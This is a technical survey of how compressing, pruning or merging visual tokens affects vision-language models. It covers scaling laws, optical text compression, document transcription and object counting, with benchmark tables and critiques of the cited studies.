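Some of the nine reasoning benchmarks barely depend on the image. Including them in the average pushes β towards zero and makes visual tokens look less useful than they are for questions that do depend on the image. Li, Goyal and colleagues also tested compressors with Vicuna-1.5, the language model in LLaVA-1.5, and included a version with no visual tokens. ScienceQA scores were 66.8 with all 576 tokens, 69.4 with one and 63.6 with none.

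To estimate how much of the image's contribution survives compression, the table shows the improvement over the no-image score as a share of the improvement with all 576 tokens. The compressor is TokenPacker, an earlier design that Li, Goyal and colleagues based theirs on.

| Visual tokens | MMBench | VQAv2 | GQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 97% | 91% | 90% | 70% |
| 16 | 96% | 89% | 87% | 65% |
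| 4 | 94% | 79% | 76% | 45% |
| 1 | 87% | 69% | 65% | 27% |

Representing the whole image with one vector preserved about two thirds of the image's contribution to scores on GQA and VQAv2. Many of their questions evidently need only a coarse impression of the scene. On TextVQA, one vector preserved only about a quarter of the image's contribution. The score fell from 58.2 to 46.2, but the model scored 41.7 without any image, probably because the prompt contained recognised text.

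ChartQA fits poorly in the reasoning group, since answering a question about a chart usually requires reading its labels and values. It probably raises β for reasoning, while ScienceQA lowers it. The nine-benchmark average is therefore a poor measure of any one skill. Neither fit includes grounding.

β also depends on the compressor. When Li, Goyal and colleagues fitted the law afresh to models using PruMerge with 36 to 576 tokens, β for reasoning was 0.041, almost as high as the reading value for their own compressor. α was still larger, at 0.077, so the preference for bigger models and fewer tokens survived, but by a much smaller margin. Learned compression isn't always better for text, either. PruMerge scored 56.0 on TextVQA with about 32 tokens, against 53.2 for TokenPacker with 36, although it scored lower on GQA and VQAv2. It may have an advantage because it leaves some patches sharp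 instead of blending all of them.

The reading result has an even narrower basis, only two benchmarks and one encoder that shrinks every image to 336 pixels. Much of the print in DocVQA is illegible at that size. A larger language model can't read letters that the encoder never resolved, which could explain why α was so low.

### Newer models at higher resolution

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, ran a similar analysis on 26 models from the InternVL and QwenVL families, with language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used four multiple-choice benchmarks that ask about details in large images, and changed the token count by resizing each image to a longer side of between 224 and 4,096 pixels. Their law adds the two sources of error instead of multiplying them:

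L(N, R) = e∞ + A / N^α + B / R^β,

where L is the error, R the number of visual tokens and e∞ the error that no amount of scaling removes. The multiplicative form had a 53% higher squared error on the same data.

The best way to divide compute between model size and visual tokens depends on the form of the scaling law. Under the multiplicative law, all of the compute should go to one or the other whenever processing the question takes no compute. Under the additive law, a larger language model reduces only the error due to model size, so at some point additional compute is better used for visual tokens. For QwenVL, the median exponents were 0.59 for model size and 0.17 for tokens. The error due to model size therefore shrinks quickly as the model grows, and most additional compute should go to visual tokens. With those medians and the compute formula fitted by Zhao, Dang and colleagues, doubling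 the compute budget would mean about 93% more tokens and a 21% larger model.

They recommend the reverse for InternVL, but the evidence is weaker. InternVL cuts each image into tiles, and the number of tiles depends mainly on the image's shape, so its token count hardly changed with image size. In nine of the twelve InternVL fits, β reached the highest value allowed.

These results show that "one token is enough" should not be carried over to high-resolution images. They don't directly refute the earlier results, because resizing removes pixels as well as tokens and the questions target small details. Reading again improved with scale. For most groups of text-reading questions, the fitted error floor was close to zero, so a larger model and more tokens would eventually remove nearly all of the error.

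A theoretical analysis gives another reason to doubt a single exponent. In *Scaling Capability in Token Space*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied how far apart a model's internal states are for two inputs that differ in n visual tokens. The expected distance grows with √n when n is small and with n when n is large. If accuracy follows that distance, as they argue, β should change with the number of tokens.

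### A page of text in 64 tokens

Optical text compression is based on the opposite expectation about reading. It renders a long text as an image and gives a language model the visual tokens in place of the text, because the image may need fewer tokens. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) tested how far text can be compressed this way, using a model trained mainly to transcribe documents.

Its encoder splits the page into 16 × 16 pixel patches and processes them in small windows. A learned compressor then merges every 16 patches into one token, and a CLIP network relates the tokens across the whole page. A 512 × 512 pixel image yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches and 64 tokens, and a 640 × 640 pixel image yields 100 tokens. The worked example has the same 16-fold reduction, but this encoder processes the print at a finer scale before compressing it, and the training data included 30 million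 document pages.

Wei and colleagues transcribed 100 English pages from the Fox benchmark. The ratio in the table is the number of text tokens on a page divided by the number of visual tokens.

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Ratio, 64 visual tokens | Precision | Ratio, 100 visual tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 10.5 | 96.5% | 6.7 | 98.5% |
| 700–800 | 28 | 11.8 | 93.8% | 7.5 | 97.3% |
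| 800–900 | 28 | 13.2 | 83.8% | 8.5 | 96.8% |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 15.1 | 85.9% | 9.7 | 96.8% |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 16.5 | 79.3% | 10.6 | 91.5% |
| 1,100–1,200 | 8 | 17.7 | 76.4% | 11.3 | 89.8% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 19.7 | 59.1% | 12.6 | 87.1% |

Precision stayed near 97% up to a ratio of about 10 and fell to about 60% near 20, though the 60% figure comes from only four pages. The ratio alone doesn't determine precision. At a ratio of about 10.5, the model reached 96.5% on short pages with 64 tokens but only 91.5% on longer pages with 100 tokens. Wei and colleagues suggest that longer documents have more complicated layouts and that their print blurs at these resolutions.

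Dense pages need many more tokens. On another benchmark, the edit distance (roughly the share of characters that need correcting) for newspapers was 0.94 with 64 tokens and still 0.65 with 256. It fell to 0.12 when the model also processed the page in tiles. Slides reached 0.12 with only 64 tokens. A newspaper page has 4,000–5,000 text tokens, so 64 visual tokens would have to carry about 70 text tokens each.

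One visual token could in principle hold ten text tokens. Specifying a text token from a vocabulary of about 129,000 entries takes at most 17 bits, while the vectors inside DeepSeek-OCR's encoder have up to 1,024 numbers. Images may not be the best way to use that capacity. In *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*, Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) found that averaging the vectors of neighbouring text tokens allowed reconstruction at least as good as DeepSeek-OCR's encoder did at the same compression ratios.

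### How much the decoder guesses

A language model can transcribe ordinary prose without seeing every letter, because it can fill many gaps from context. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* by rendering three versions of the Fox texts: the original prose, a version with key words replaced by absurd alternatives of similar shape, and random letters arranged in word-like groups.

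| Text | 64 visual tokens | 100 visual tokens | 256 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prose | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd word substitutions | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The substitutions lowered precision by 11 points with 64 tokens and by less than one point with 256. The model evidently relies more on context when it has less visual information. In one example it transcribed "Squeaker" as "Square".

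Liang and colleagues go further and attribute most of the accuracy in the compressed modes to language habits, because random letters reduced it sharply. That conclusion is too strong, because random letters not only remove the context that helps the decoder but also give the visual tokens more information to hold. A letter drawn at random from 52 upper- and lower-case forms carries 5.7 bits, far more than a letter of English prose, which is largely predictable from the surrounding words.

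Other models, including some that compress far less, also did badly on the random letters. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 98.7% to 56.8%. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional system that first finds text and then recognises it, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%, so the letters were legible. The weakness seems to come largely from how vision-language models learn to read, and heavy compression makes it worse.

Two of the other failures that Liang and colleagues report have simpler explanations. DeepSeek-OCR correctly answered only about 20% of four-option questions about the pages. They take this as a sign that compression destroyed the meaning, but the model scored just 27.7% when given the actual text, and Wei and colleagues had not trained it to follow instructions. Its transcriptions collapsed completely at around 8,500 to 10,500 text tokens. The model's sequence length is 8,192 tokens, so it would have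 failed to write out a text that long even if compression had lost nothing.

### Where visual tokens run out of room

In *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how much text a fixed number of visual tokens can hold by adding more text to images. They shuffled blocks of text to make long passages less predictable, although each block remained ordinary English. DeepSeek-OCR made almost no errors up to a certain length. As the text grew to roughly twice that length, its errors varied widely from one image to the next, and beyond that it failed consistently.

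Zhuang and colleagues investigated why results varied so much in the middle range by shifting the text a few pixels at a time, which changes where patch boundaries cut through letters. For nearly every badly transcribed image in this range, at least one position brought the error below 5%. The encoder could therefore preserve the text, but poor alignment had made it unreadable. Shifting did not help images beyond the second threshold.

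Zhuang and colleagues attribute the final collapse to the capacity of the tokens. To rule out small print as the cause, they pasted short and long texts onto canvases of the same size, with equally small letters, and the model still read the short texts better. This shows that letter size isn't the only cause, but it doesn't isolate capacity, because the long texts, with more than 15,000 characters, also require a much longer transcription, in which one early mistake can cause errors in the rest. InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL went through the same three stages, so the pattern isn't unique to DeepSeek-OCR.

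### Transcribing a text and using it

A model can transcribe a compressed page and still answer questions about it less well. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (Ge, 2026) compared text with rendered images on QuALITY, which has 2,086 multiple-choice questions about articles of about 5,900 text tokens. The table includes three general-purpose models and Glyph, which its developers trained to read compressed text from images.

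| Model | Text tokens per visual token | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.36 | 92.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.41 | 92.7% | 80.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 1.78 | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.97 | 93.9% | 91.2% |
| Glyph | 1.79 | 79.3% | 68.1% |

These ratios are far below the factor of 10 at which DeepSeek-OCR transcribed accurately. At a ratio of 1.36, Qwen3.8 transcribed 98.7% of the words in the same images. To check whether the missing words caused the wrong answers, Ge located the sentences the model had quoted as evidence when it worked from text. The transcriptions contained nearly all the words in 93.3% of those sentences for questions the model answered correctly from text but not from images, and in 94.8% for questions it answered correctly from both. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

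The four general-purpose models that Ge tested also reasoned for longer when they worked from images, generating 1.5 to 3.5 times as many tokens as they did from text. This made images more expensive than text for two of them, despite the shorter input. When Kimi-K3 received its own transcription as text, its accuracy and the length of its reasoning returned to normal. The visual tokens had contained the information it needed, but it used that information less reliably in visual form.

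## Removing tokens from forms, receipts and long documents

On many document pages, a third to a half of the area is blank, and removing the visual tokens for that area has almost no effect on a model's performance. Removing tokens from the printed part does much more harm, because a digit in a total or a letter in a surname usually appears only once and can't be recovered from the text around it. How many tokens a method can remove therefore depends on the task. A model can often answer a single question with a fifth of the page's tokens, but with most current methods it needs about half to transcribe the page, which is roughly what remains after the blank areas are removed.

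### Blank paper and irreplaceable characters

In *LayoutLite*, Liu, Wan and Jin (2026) removed individual tokens from the input of FireRed-OCR, a model that transcribes documents. Removing the tokens that covered certain digits made the model skip those digits and transcribe the rest, while removing tokens over blank areas did not change the output. Evidently, mixing between patches in the encoder had not left a usable copy of the digits in the remaining tokens.

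In *PixelPrune*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a page repeats. They cut images into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, each the area of one visual token in Qwen3-VL, and counted the blocks with an exact duplicate in the same image. Most duplicates are plain background. Their method predicts each block from its neighbours and drops it if the prediction is exactly right, so a program could rebuild the original page from the remaining blocks. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on InfoVQA (questions about infographics), MMLongBench-Doc (questions about long documents) and olmOCRBench (transcription).

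| Benchmark | Duplicate blocks | Kept by PixelPrune | Score, all tokens | Score, PixelPrune | Score, same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 33.4% | 70.1% | 95.7 | 95.5 | 72.8 |
| InfoVQA | 28.6% | 76.7% | 83.1 | 82.8 | 75.5 |
| ChartQA | 40.8% | 73.1% | 83.4 | 82.9 | 66.0 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 52.4% | 50.3% | 38.0 | 38.2 | 23.5 |
| olmOCRBench | 46.6% | 56.9% | 54.7 | 54.3 | 40.0 |

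Removing 30% of the blocks at random cut the DocVQA score by 24%, about what we would expect if a typical answer depended on one particular block. Removing the same number of duplicate blocks lowered it by only 0.2 points.

This saving is largely specific to documents and screenshots. On three benchmarks of detailed photographs, the same rule kept at least 96% of the tokens. The rule also misses some of the blank area in scanned pages, because noise makes patches of white paper differ slightly. When Wang and colleagues let each pixel differ from its prediction by up to a tenth of the brightness range, the share of DocVQA tokens kept fell from 70% to 45%. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 91.7 with this smaller set and 92.7 with all the tokens.

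### Finding text before the encoder runs

Son, Choi and Yun (2025), in *Index-Preserving Lightweight Token Pruning for Efficient Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small classifier to separate text from background and placed it in front of Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder. Pruning the background before encoding saves computation in both the encoder and the language model.

The classifier has about 203,000 parameters and processes one patch of 28 × 28 pixels at a time. Son and colleagues trained it on patches from 800 document images, labelling a patch as text if it overlapped any box drawn by a text detector. Accuracy was lower with patches 14 pixels wide. On an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch, a 12-point character is 30 to 35 pixels high, so a 14-pixel patch shows only part of a stroke, which can look like noise.

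The classifier labels each patch separately, so it leaves holes in lines of text. To fill them, Son and colleagues applied 3 × 3 max-pooling to the map of kept patches, which keeps a patch if the classifier marked it or any of its eight neighbours as text. This can recover the edge of a letter or a decimal point beside a recognised digit.

They tested the method on four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. In the parsing tasks, the models output formulas and tables in a structured format, while in CORD and SROIE they extract key fields from receipts. The table gives the range of changes, in points, across the four sizes.

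| Task | Pruning alone | Pruning with max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing scanned documents | −7.0 to −13.6 | +1.7 to −2.7 |
| Parsing photographed documents | −4.5 to −16.6 | +1.5 to −2.7 |
| CORD, F1 | −24.3 to −30.8 | −3.3 to −5.3 |
| SROIE, F1 | −13.7 to −15.4 | 0.0 to −0.8 |

Pruning alone removed 65.7% of the tokens on average, and pruning with max-pooling removed 41.6%. Max-pooling restored about a quarter of the page, all of it next to recognised text, and that quarter therefore contained most of the information missing after pruning alone.

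F1 is strict here because one wrong character makes a whole field wrong. For the 3-billion-parameter model on SROIE, pruning alone lowered F1 by 15.4 points, but a score that gives partial credit for nearly correct output fell by only 2.7. The model was apparently losing a few characters from many fields. A larger language model helped little on CORD, probably because context rarely reveals a missing price. The loss there was still 24.3 points at 72 billion parameters.

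Some of the remaining loss on CORD came from two receipts that scored zero because the classifier removed every patch. Max-pooling couldn't restore any of them, since it only restores the neighbours of patches that were kept. CORD's standard test set has 100 receipts, so if Son and colleagues used all of it, these two could account for nearly 2 of the 3 to 5 points lost.

### Why receipts need the original indices

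Each kept patch retains its original index, as in GAP, the fix for grounding. Son and colleagues tested how much this matters in the 3-billion-parameter model by keeping the same patches and changing only their numbering.

| Numbering | Parsing scans | CORD, F1 | SROIE, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 62.4 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| Original indices | 61.8 | 83.0 | 87.9 |
| Renumbered in order | 36.2 | 38.8 | 40.7 |
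| Random | 16.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 |

Renumbering cut F1 by more than half, even though the pixels were the same. In this respect, reading a receipt is more like grounding than general question answering, which was little affected when Chien and colleagues changed LLaVA's position IDs. To read a receipt, the model has to match each price to the item on the same line. The damage may also be greater because pruning happens before the encoder, so wrong indices disrupt both the encoder and the language model.

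The same problem probably explains why ToMe, the merging method, scored only 6.0 on CORD and zero on SROIE. Son and colleagues merged only 1% of the tokens in each encoder layer, which would leave about 72% after 32 layers. They attribute the low scores to the way ToMe rearranges tokens when merging them.

These results come from favourable conditions, because Son and colleagues chose English documents with wide margins. The classifier would have much less to remove from a full page of small print.

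### DocPrune's three stages

*DocPrune* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) prunes tokens based on the question as well as the layout. It adds three pruning stages to M3DocRAG, a system that retrieves the pages most relevant to a question and passes them to Qwen2-VL-7B for an answer. None of the stages requires retraining.

The first removes background. It takes the most common grey value on the page as the colour of the paper and, in the single-page setting, drops any block in which more than 90% of the pixels are close to that value. A 28 × 28 block has 784 pixels, so it could contain up to 78 pixels of ink, enough for a full stop or a minus sign, and still be dropped. Losing such a mark would rarely affect the answer to a question but would be an error in a transcript.

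The second stage removes content unrelated to the question. The retrieval step has already produced vectors for the question's words and each page's regions, so DocPrune scores each region by adding up its similarities to those words. It then blurs the map of scores to protect neighboring regions too, because the regions that match tend to contain the question's keywords, while the answer is often beside them. Without blurring, DocPrune could keep the word "total" and discard the amount.

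The third stage works inside the language model and decides when to prune. At each layer it calculates

cˡ = ‖xˡ‖,

the length of the last token's vector x at layer l. Choi and colleagues found that longer vectors go with more accurate answers, and they treat the length as a sign of how well the model has understood the page. Once it passes a threshold, DocPrune drops the visual tokens that receive little attention from the last token. Waiting matters for the same reason as with FastV. When Choi and colleagues removed 90% of the tokens in early layers, selection by attention was no better than random, but it improved sharply after layer 15 and was best around layer 20.

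In one example, a page starts with 2,508 tokens. Removing the background leaves 1,340, removing content unrelated to the question leaves 460, and the last stage leaves 168, or 7% of the original. The remaining tokens still cover both the answer and the words that identify it.

The table compares methods on M3DocVQA, a benchmark of questions over a large collection of documents. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and speed is in questions per second.

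| Pages | Method | F1 | Encoder speed | Language model speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All tokens | 30.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 | FastV | 28.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 1 | DivPrune | 30.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | DocPrune | 32.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 4 | All tokens | 36.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | FastV | 33.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | DivPrune | 35.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | DocPrune | 37.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

With four pages, DocPrune roughly tripled the speed of both parts and raised F1 by one point. DivPrune made the language model stage slower, because comparing thousands of tokens with one another took longer than processing them.

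Most of DocPrune's benefit came from its first stage, which removes the tokens that cover blank paper. With one page, this stage alone accounted for about 84% of the time saved in the encoder and 72% of the time saved in the language model. With four pages, it also accounted for 0.8 points of the one-point rise in F1.

That rise is weak evidence that pruning helps a model answer, though the evidence that pruning did no harm is stronger. DocPrune also removes the background before retrieval, so the system may have found better pages. Choi and colleagues tuned the thresholds separately for one, two and four pages, which could account for part of a gain this small. On MMLongBench-Doc, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and four pages, F1 rose by only 0.3.

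### Answering a question and transcribing a page

Answering a question usually requires only one region of a page. When Choi and colleagues kept only the 10% of tokens that received the most attention at layer 20, F1 fell from 30.8 to 29.7, which shows that the answers depended on little of the page. This is not a practical way to save computation, because finding those tokens required a first pass over the whole page. In normal use with one page, DocPrune removed 81% of tokens on average across the language model's layers.

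Transcription leaves much less room for removing tokens. The usual test is OmniDocBench, which the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as 1,651 PDF pages of ten document types. Its overall score averages the scores for text, formulas and tables. Liu, Wan and Jin used it to test LayoutLite, a small network that scores each token after the encoder and learns to drop those that can be removed without changing the transcript. The text column gives edit distance, where lower is better.

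| Tokens removed | Overall | Text | Formulas | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.8 | 0.044 | 94.3 | 88.3 |
| 20% | 92.7 | 0.045 | 94.5 | 88.2 |
| 50% | 91.4 | 0.056 | 93.1 | 86.8 |
| 55% | 90.2 | 0.057 | 91.9 | 84.4 |
| 60% | 84.4 | 0.063 | 88.1 | 71.3 |
| 65% | 65.1 | 0.093 | 70.8 | 33.8 |
| 70% | 49.4 | 0.188 | 48.4 | 18.6 |

We would expect the sudden drop after 55% if LayoutLite removed blank paper first and then content. Training may also have contributed, because Liu, Wan and Jin trained the network to remove half of the tokens, and it may rank the remaining half poorly.

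Two general-purpose selectors, FastV and DivPrune, lost far more of their score on transcription than on question answering when half of the tokens were removed. FastV retained 93% of its score with all tokens on M3DocVQA but 68% on OmniDocBench, while DivPrune retained 99% and 80%. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ between the two benchmarks and because the M3DocVQA score was low even with all tokens, which means that many questions fail for reasons unrelated to pruning.

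*Carry the Fine Print* (Huang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) provided the DivPrune result for transcription and showed that half is not a hard limit. Its method adds the content of discarded tokens to the nearest kept ones, along with the direction it came from, so that identical digits in neighbouring table cells remain distinguishable. OvisOCR2 scored 96.1 with all its tokens. With this method, it scored 95.9 with 75% of them, 94.6 with 50% and 87.4 with 25%. Carrying over the discarded content raised the score by 3.6 points when 25% of tokens were kept, but changed it by less than 0.1 at 50%. This fits the view that most of the first half of the tokens removed are blank. At 25%, however, shrinking the page image scored higher than the method, at 90.4.

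In transcription, a model that loses its place on a page may also repeat itself until it reaches the output limit, a risk that short answers largely avoid. OvisOCR2 did this on 10 of the 1,651 pages with all its visual tokens, and on 186 when DivPrune removed half of them. These long outputs can cancel the time saved by pruning. In a batch of 200 pages, the unpruned model finished in 71 seconds, the method of Huang, Zhang and Chen in 124, and DivPrune in 206.

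A compressor trained for one task may not suit another. Huang, Zhang and Chen report that their compressor, trained on transcripts, does not preserve question-answering performance without further training on questions.

### Dense pages, tables and infographics

Removing tokens saves the least on infographics because colour and pictures fill space that would be blank on a letter. When Choi and colleagues added DocPrune to another retrieval system, VDocRAG, the encoder ran 1.7 times as fast on DUDE, a varied set of documents, but only 1.3 times as fast on the infographics in InfoVQA. Accuracy on InfoVQA fell from 56.2 to 55.1 when the system searched only that benchmark's pages, and rose from 49.2 to 49.8 when it searched a larger mixed collection.

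Blank space in tables can carry meaning because it separates columns and marks empty cells. This may be why tables deteriorated first in LayoutLite's results. It may also help explain why PixelPrune's score fell when Liu, Wan and Jin tested it on FireRed-OCR. Removing 44% of the tokens lowered the OmniDocBench score from 92.8 to 86.9, even though PixelPrune's default setting drops only blocks that exactly match their prediction. LayoutLite removed 45% and scored 91.8. Liu, Wan and Jin attribute PixelPrune's weakness to pages with complex backgrounds. Separate scores for text, formulas and tables would show whether lost table structure also contributed.

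Charts have plenty of empty space, but pruning much beyond it lowers accuracy. The looser matching rule that lowered the DocVQA score by one point lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's ChartQA score by four. Wang and colleagues suggest that charts require reasoning about layout as well as reading. In *VPRune*, six existing methods removed 70% of the tokens from FastVLM-1.5B, which starts with only 256. The ChartQA score fell from 77.3 to between 29.1 and 54.4, while the score on the hardest POPE set fell from 88.0 to between 77.6 and 87.3.

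Accuracy on small print falls most when a fixed share of tokens is removed. DeepSeek-OCR already compresses pages heavily, using 400 tokens in one of its modes. In *RTPrune*, Wan, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of these, leaving 300, with a selector designed for that model. The score on long passages of tiny text fell from 76.9 to 42.1. When they let the share depend on how much text each page contained, the model kept 336 tokens on average and scored 73.8. Part of the recovery comes from the 36 extra tokens, but the rest probably comes from pruning crowded pages less than sparse ones.

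## Counting objects after tokens are removed or merged

Few studies have measured how token reduction affects counting, and most of those found small losses or none. This is surprising because a model needs some information about every object to count them all. But the models in these studies count poorly even with all their visual tokens, and most of the tests involve only a few objects, so these results are weak evidence that token reduction does little harm to counting.

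### The few direct measurements

Broad comparisons of reduction methods mostly leave out counting. Peng and colleagues report no separate counting score in UniPruneBench. Neither the benchmarks in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025) nor the nine that Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026) chose for *How Much Can We Prune?* include a dedicated counting test. Endo and colleagues did test counting, using TallyQA, and the score fell by only 3.7% when FastV removed 75% of the visual tokens.

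*QMoP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTCBench, a benchmark to measure what compression loses. One of its five parts combines counting with spatial relations. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on that part, from experiments that reduce its 576 visual tokens to 144 or 64. In resampling, a small set of learned queries gathers information from the whole image.

| Method | Type | Score |
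|---|---|---|
| All tokens | – | 47.4 |
| LDP-v2 | Pooling | 48.3 |
| TokenPacker | Pooling | 47.8 |
| C-Abstractor | Pooling | 47.8 |
| Pixel-Shuffle | Pooling | 47.0 |
| Pruning part of QMoP | Pruning, with training | 47.4 |
| MQT-LLaVA | Resampling | 46.1 |
| FasterVLM | Pruning, no training | 43.5 |

Pooling did not measurably lower the score. FasterVLM, which selects tokens by class-token attention, lost the most, but the scores are consistent with a test set of about 230 questions, so the loss would be only about nine correct answers. The pruning method that Li, Li and colleagues trained together with the language model matched the score with all tokens. Part of FasterVLM's loss may therefore arise because the language model was not trained on incomplete sets of tokens.

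MME's count subtask is even smaller, with two yes/no questions for each of 30 images. Its score, out of 200, adds the percentage of correct answers to the percentage of images with both answers correct. Baek and colleagues kept 64 tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and measured scores of 120 for attention-based selection and 140 for diversity-based selection. As few as four answers could account for that difference. They give no count score for the full model, so the results don't show how much either method lowered the score.

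In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, Che, Quan and colleagues (2026) report the one large loss. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B with a C-Abstractor, which pools patches using learned filters, on two sets of photographs, where each photograph shows 2 to 10 of the named object. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 37.0% on PixMo-Count and from 89.8% to 29.5% on CountBenchQA. They attribute both drops to aggressive token reduction.

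Scores on two spatial reasoning tests also fell by half, so the damage was not specific to counting. Honeybee, an older model built around the C-Abstractor, scored 54.8% on CountBenchQA. In LLaVA-1.5, the same design did not lower the score on the counting and spatial part of VTCBench, although it lowered the scores on the other four parts. A poor fit between the new component and the rest of Qwen3-VL is therefore a more likely cause than the number of tokens.

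### Why counting should be fragile

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count black stones on Go boards, with each stone the size of one patch. When they masked the tokens of one to five stones, the model's count fell by exactly the number of stones masked.

If pruning had the same effect, keeping a random quarter of the tokens would reduce a count of 20 to about five. Larger models should lose less on ordinary photographs, where an object usually covers several patches. Their encoders also have many more layers than the Go model, which has two, so more information about an object can spread to other tokens.

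Selecting tokens for variety, as DivPrune and DART do, seems especially risky for counting when objects produce identical tokens. If two birds did, DivPrune would select the second bird's tokens last. This rarely happens in photographs, because the birds' poses, lighting and surroundings differ.

The MME result does not indicate that diversity-based selection is worse for counting. In examples from Baek and colleagues, attention-based selection concentrates on part of the scene and misses objects, while diversity-based selection sometimes leads the model to report objects that are not there.

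Their captioning results show the same trade-off. With 64 tokens, DivPrune's captions mentioned 76.4% of the objects present, against 69.3% for FasterVLM. But 18.0% of the objects its captions mentioned were absent from the image, against 13.5% for FasterVLM. These figures are for kinds of object, not individual instances, but they suggest that pruning can raise a count as well as lower it.

### Merging two identical objects

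Merging keeps some information from every token, but it can change the attention weight each object receives. Suppose an image has two identical object tokens and one background token, all with the same attention score. Attention turns scores into weights that add up to 1, so each token gets 1/3 and the two object tokens together get 2/3. If a method merges the two object tokens into one, the merged token and the background token each get 1/2, as though the image contained one object.

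ToMe corrects for this by adding the logarithm of the group size to the score:

weights = softmax(q·k / √d + log s),

where q·k / √d is the usual attention score and s is the number of original tokens in the merged one. The softmax function exponentiates each score before dividing by the total, so adding log 2 doubles the merged token's share before that division. The weights become 2/3 and 1/3 again. If the two tokens were truly identical, the result of the attention step is exactly what it was before merging.

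The correction can't restore the objects' separate locations. The merged token has one position, so the model can no longer attend to the left object without the right one. If the tokens differed, averaging them also blurs the details that distinguished them. The correction also needs the group size at every later attention layer. If a method merges tokens in the encoder and doesn't pass their sizes to the language model, the attention weights there go back to 1/2 and 1/2.

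Grounding results suggest how much spatial detail token merging can lose. When Yin and colleagues used ToMe to reduce its tokens to 40%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 40.7% on the usual box-overlap test for one RefCOCO set. It scored 67.4% on a looser test based only on the centre of the box. The model often located the object roughly but got its extent wrong. Rough locations might be enough to count scattered objects but not crowded ones.

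Even perfectly restored weights express a proportion rather than a number. Che, Quan and colleagues describe an idealised attention head in which n identical object tokens, out of M image tokens, together receive the share

A(n) = nr / [M + n(r − 1)],

where r is the weight of an object token relative to a background token. With M = 100 and r = 10, the second object raises the share by 0.078, while the tenth raises it by only 0.029. They use this to explain why neighbouring counts become harder to tell apart as the number of objects grows.

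For a given r, the share in this formula depends only on n / M, so one object among 25 tokens receives the same share as four among 100, about 29%. Pruning only background tokens would therefore raise the share even if every object were kept, and the model might count too many. Random pruning would delete some of the objects but keep their proportion about the same on average. ToMe's correction would avoid the increase, because merged background would keep its original weight. These predictions apply to an idealised head, and real models may count in other ways.

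### How well models count with all their tokens

Even when they keep every visual token, models count much less accurately as the number of objects grows. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on photographs and on images of black dots. The table shows exact accuracy on photographs for five of them. The last column gives the largest number of dots up to which accuracy stayed at 80% or more.

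| Model | 2–10 objects | 8–80 objects | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 11.0% | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% | 12.0% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4% | 24.0% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88.9% | 52.0% | 150 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.2% | 51.0% | 150 |

The dot ranges are uncertain (for Gemini 3.1 Pro the 95% interval runs from 50 to 200), but the differences between models are very large. All nine models counted up to four dots almost perfectly. Even the strongest models counted correctly in only about half of the photographs with 8 to 80 objects.

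Earlier studies found the same decline. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025), relative errors were mostly below 10% for fewer than ten objects and rose steeply beyond 30. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models had to count up to 20 of each shape. Gemini 2.5 Flash was exactly right 58% of the time with one type of shape, but 30% with three. Its average error with one type was 4%, so most wrong answers were close.

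LLaVA-1.5, the usual test model for pruning, is particularly poor at counting. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed it images of one to ten black dots. It gave the right number 24% of the time and was off by 4.5 on average. If the ten counts were equally common, answering "five" every time would be off by only 2.5 on average. On realistic generated images, the model was right 54% of the time.

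The studies disagree about where counting fails. Pang and colleagues trained their Go model to count up to 49 stones in images and up to 99 characters in text. Its accuracy on images fell from 100% to zero once there were more than 49 stones. Yet a simple classifier applied to the encoder's output found every stone on boards with up to 120 stones. The model was also more than 70% accurate at judging whether an image and a text contained the same number of items, for 50 to 99 stones. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model had represented the quantity but could not turn it into a number word.

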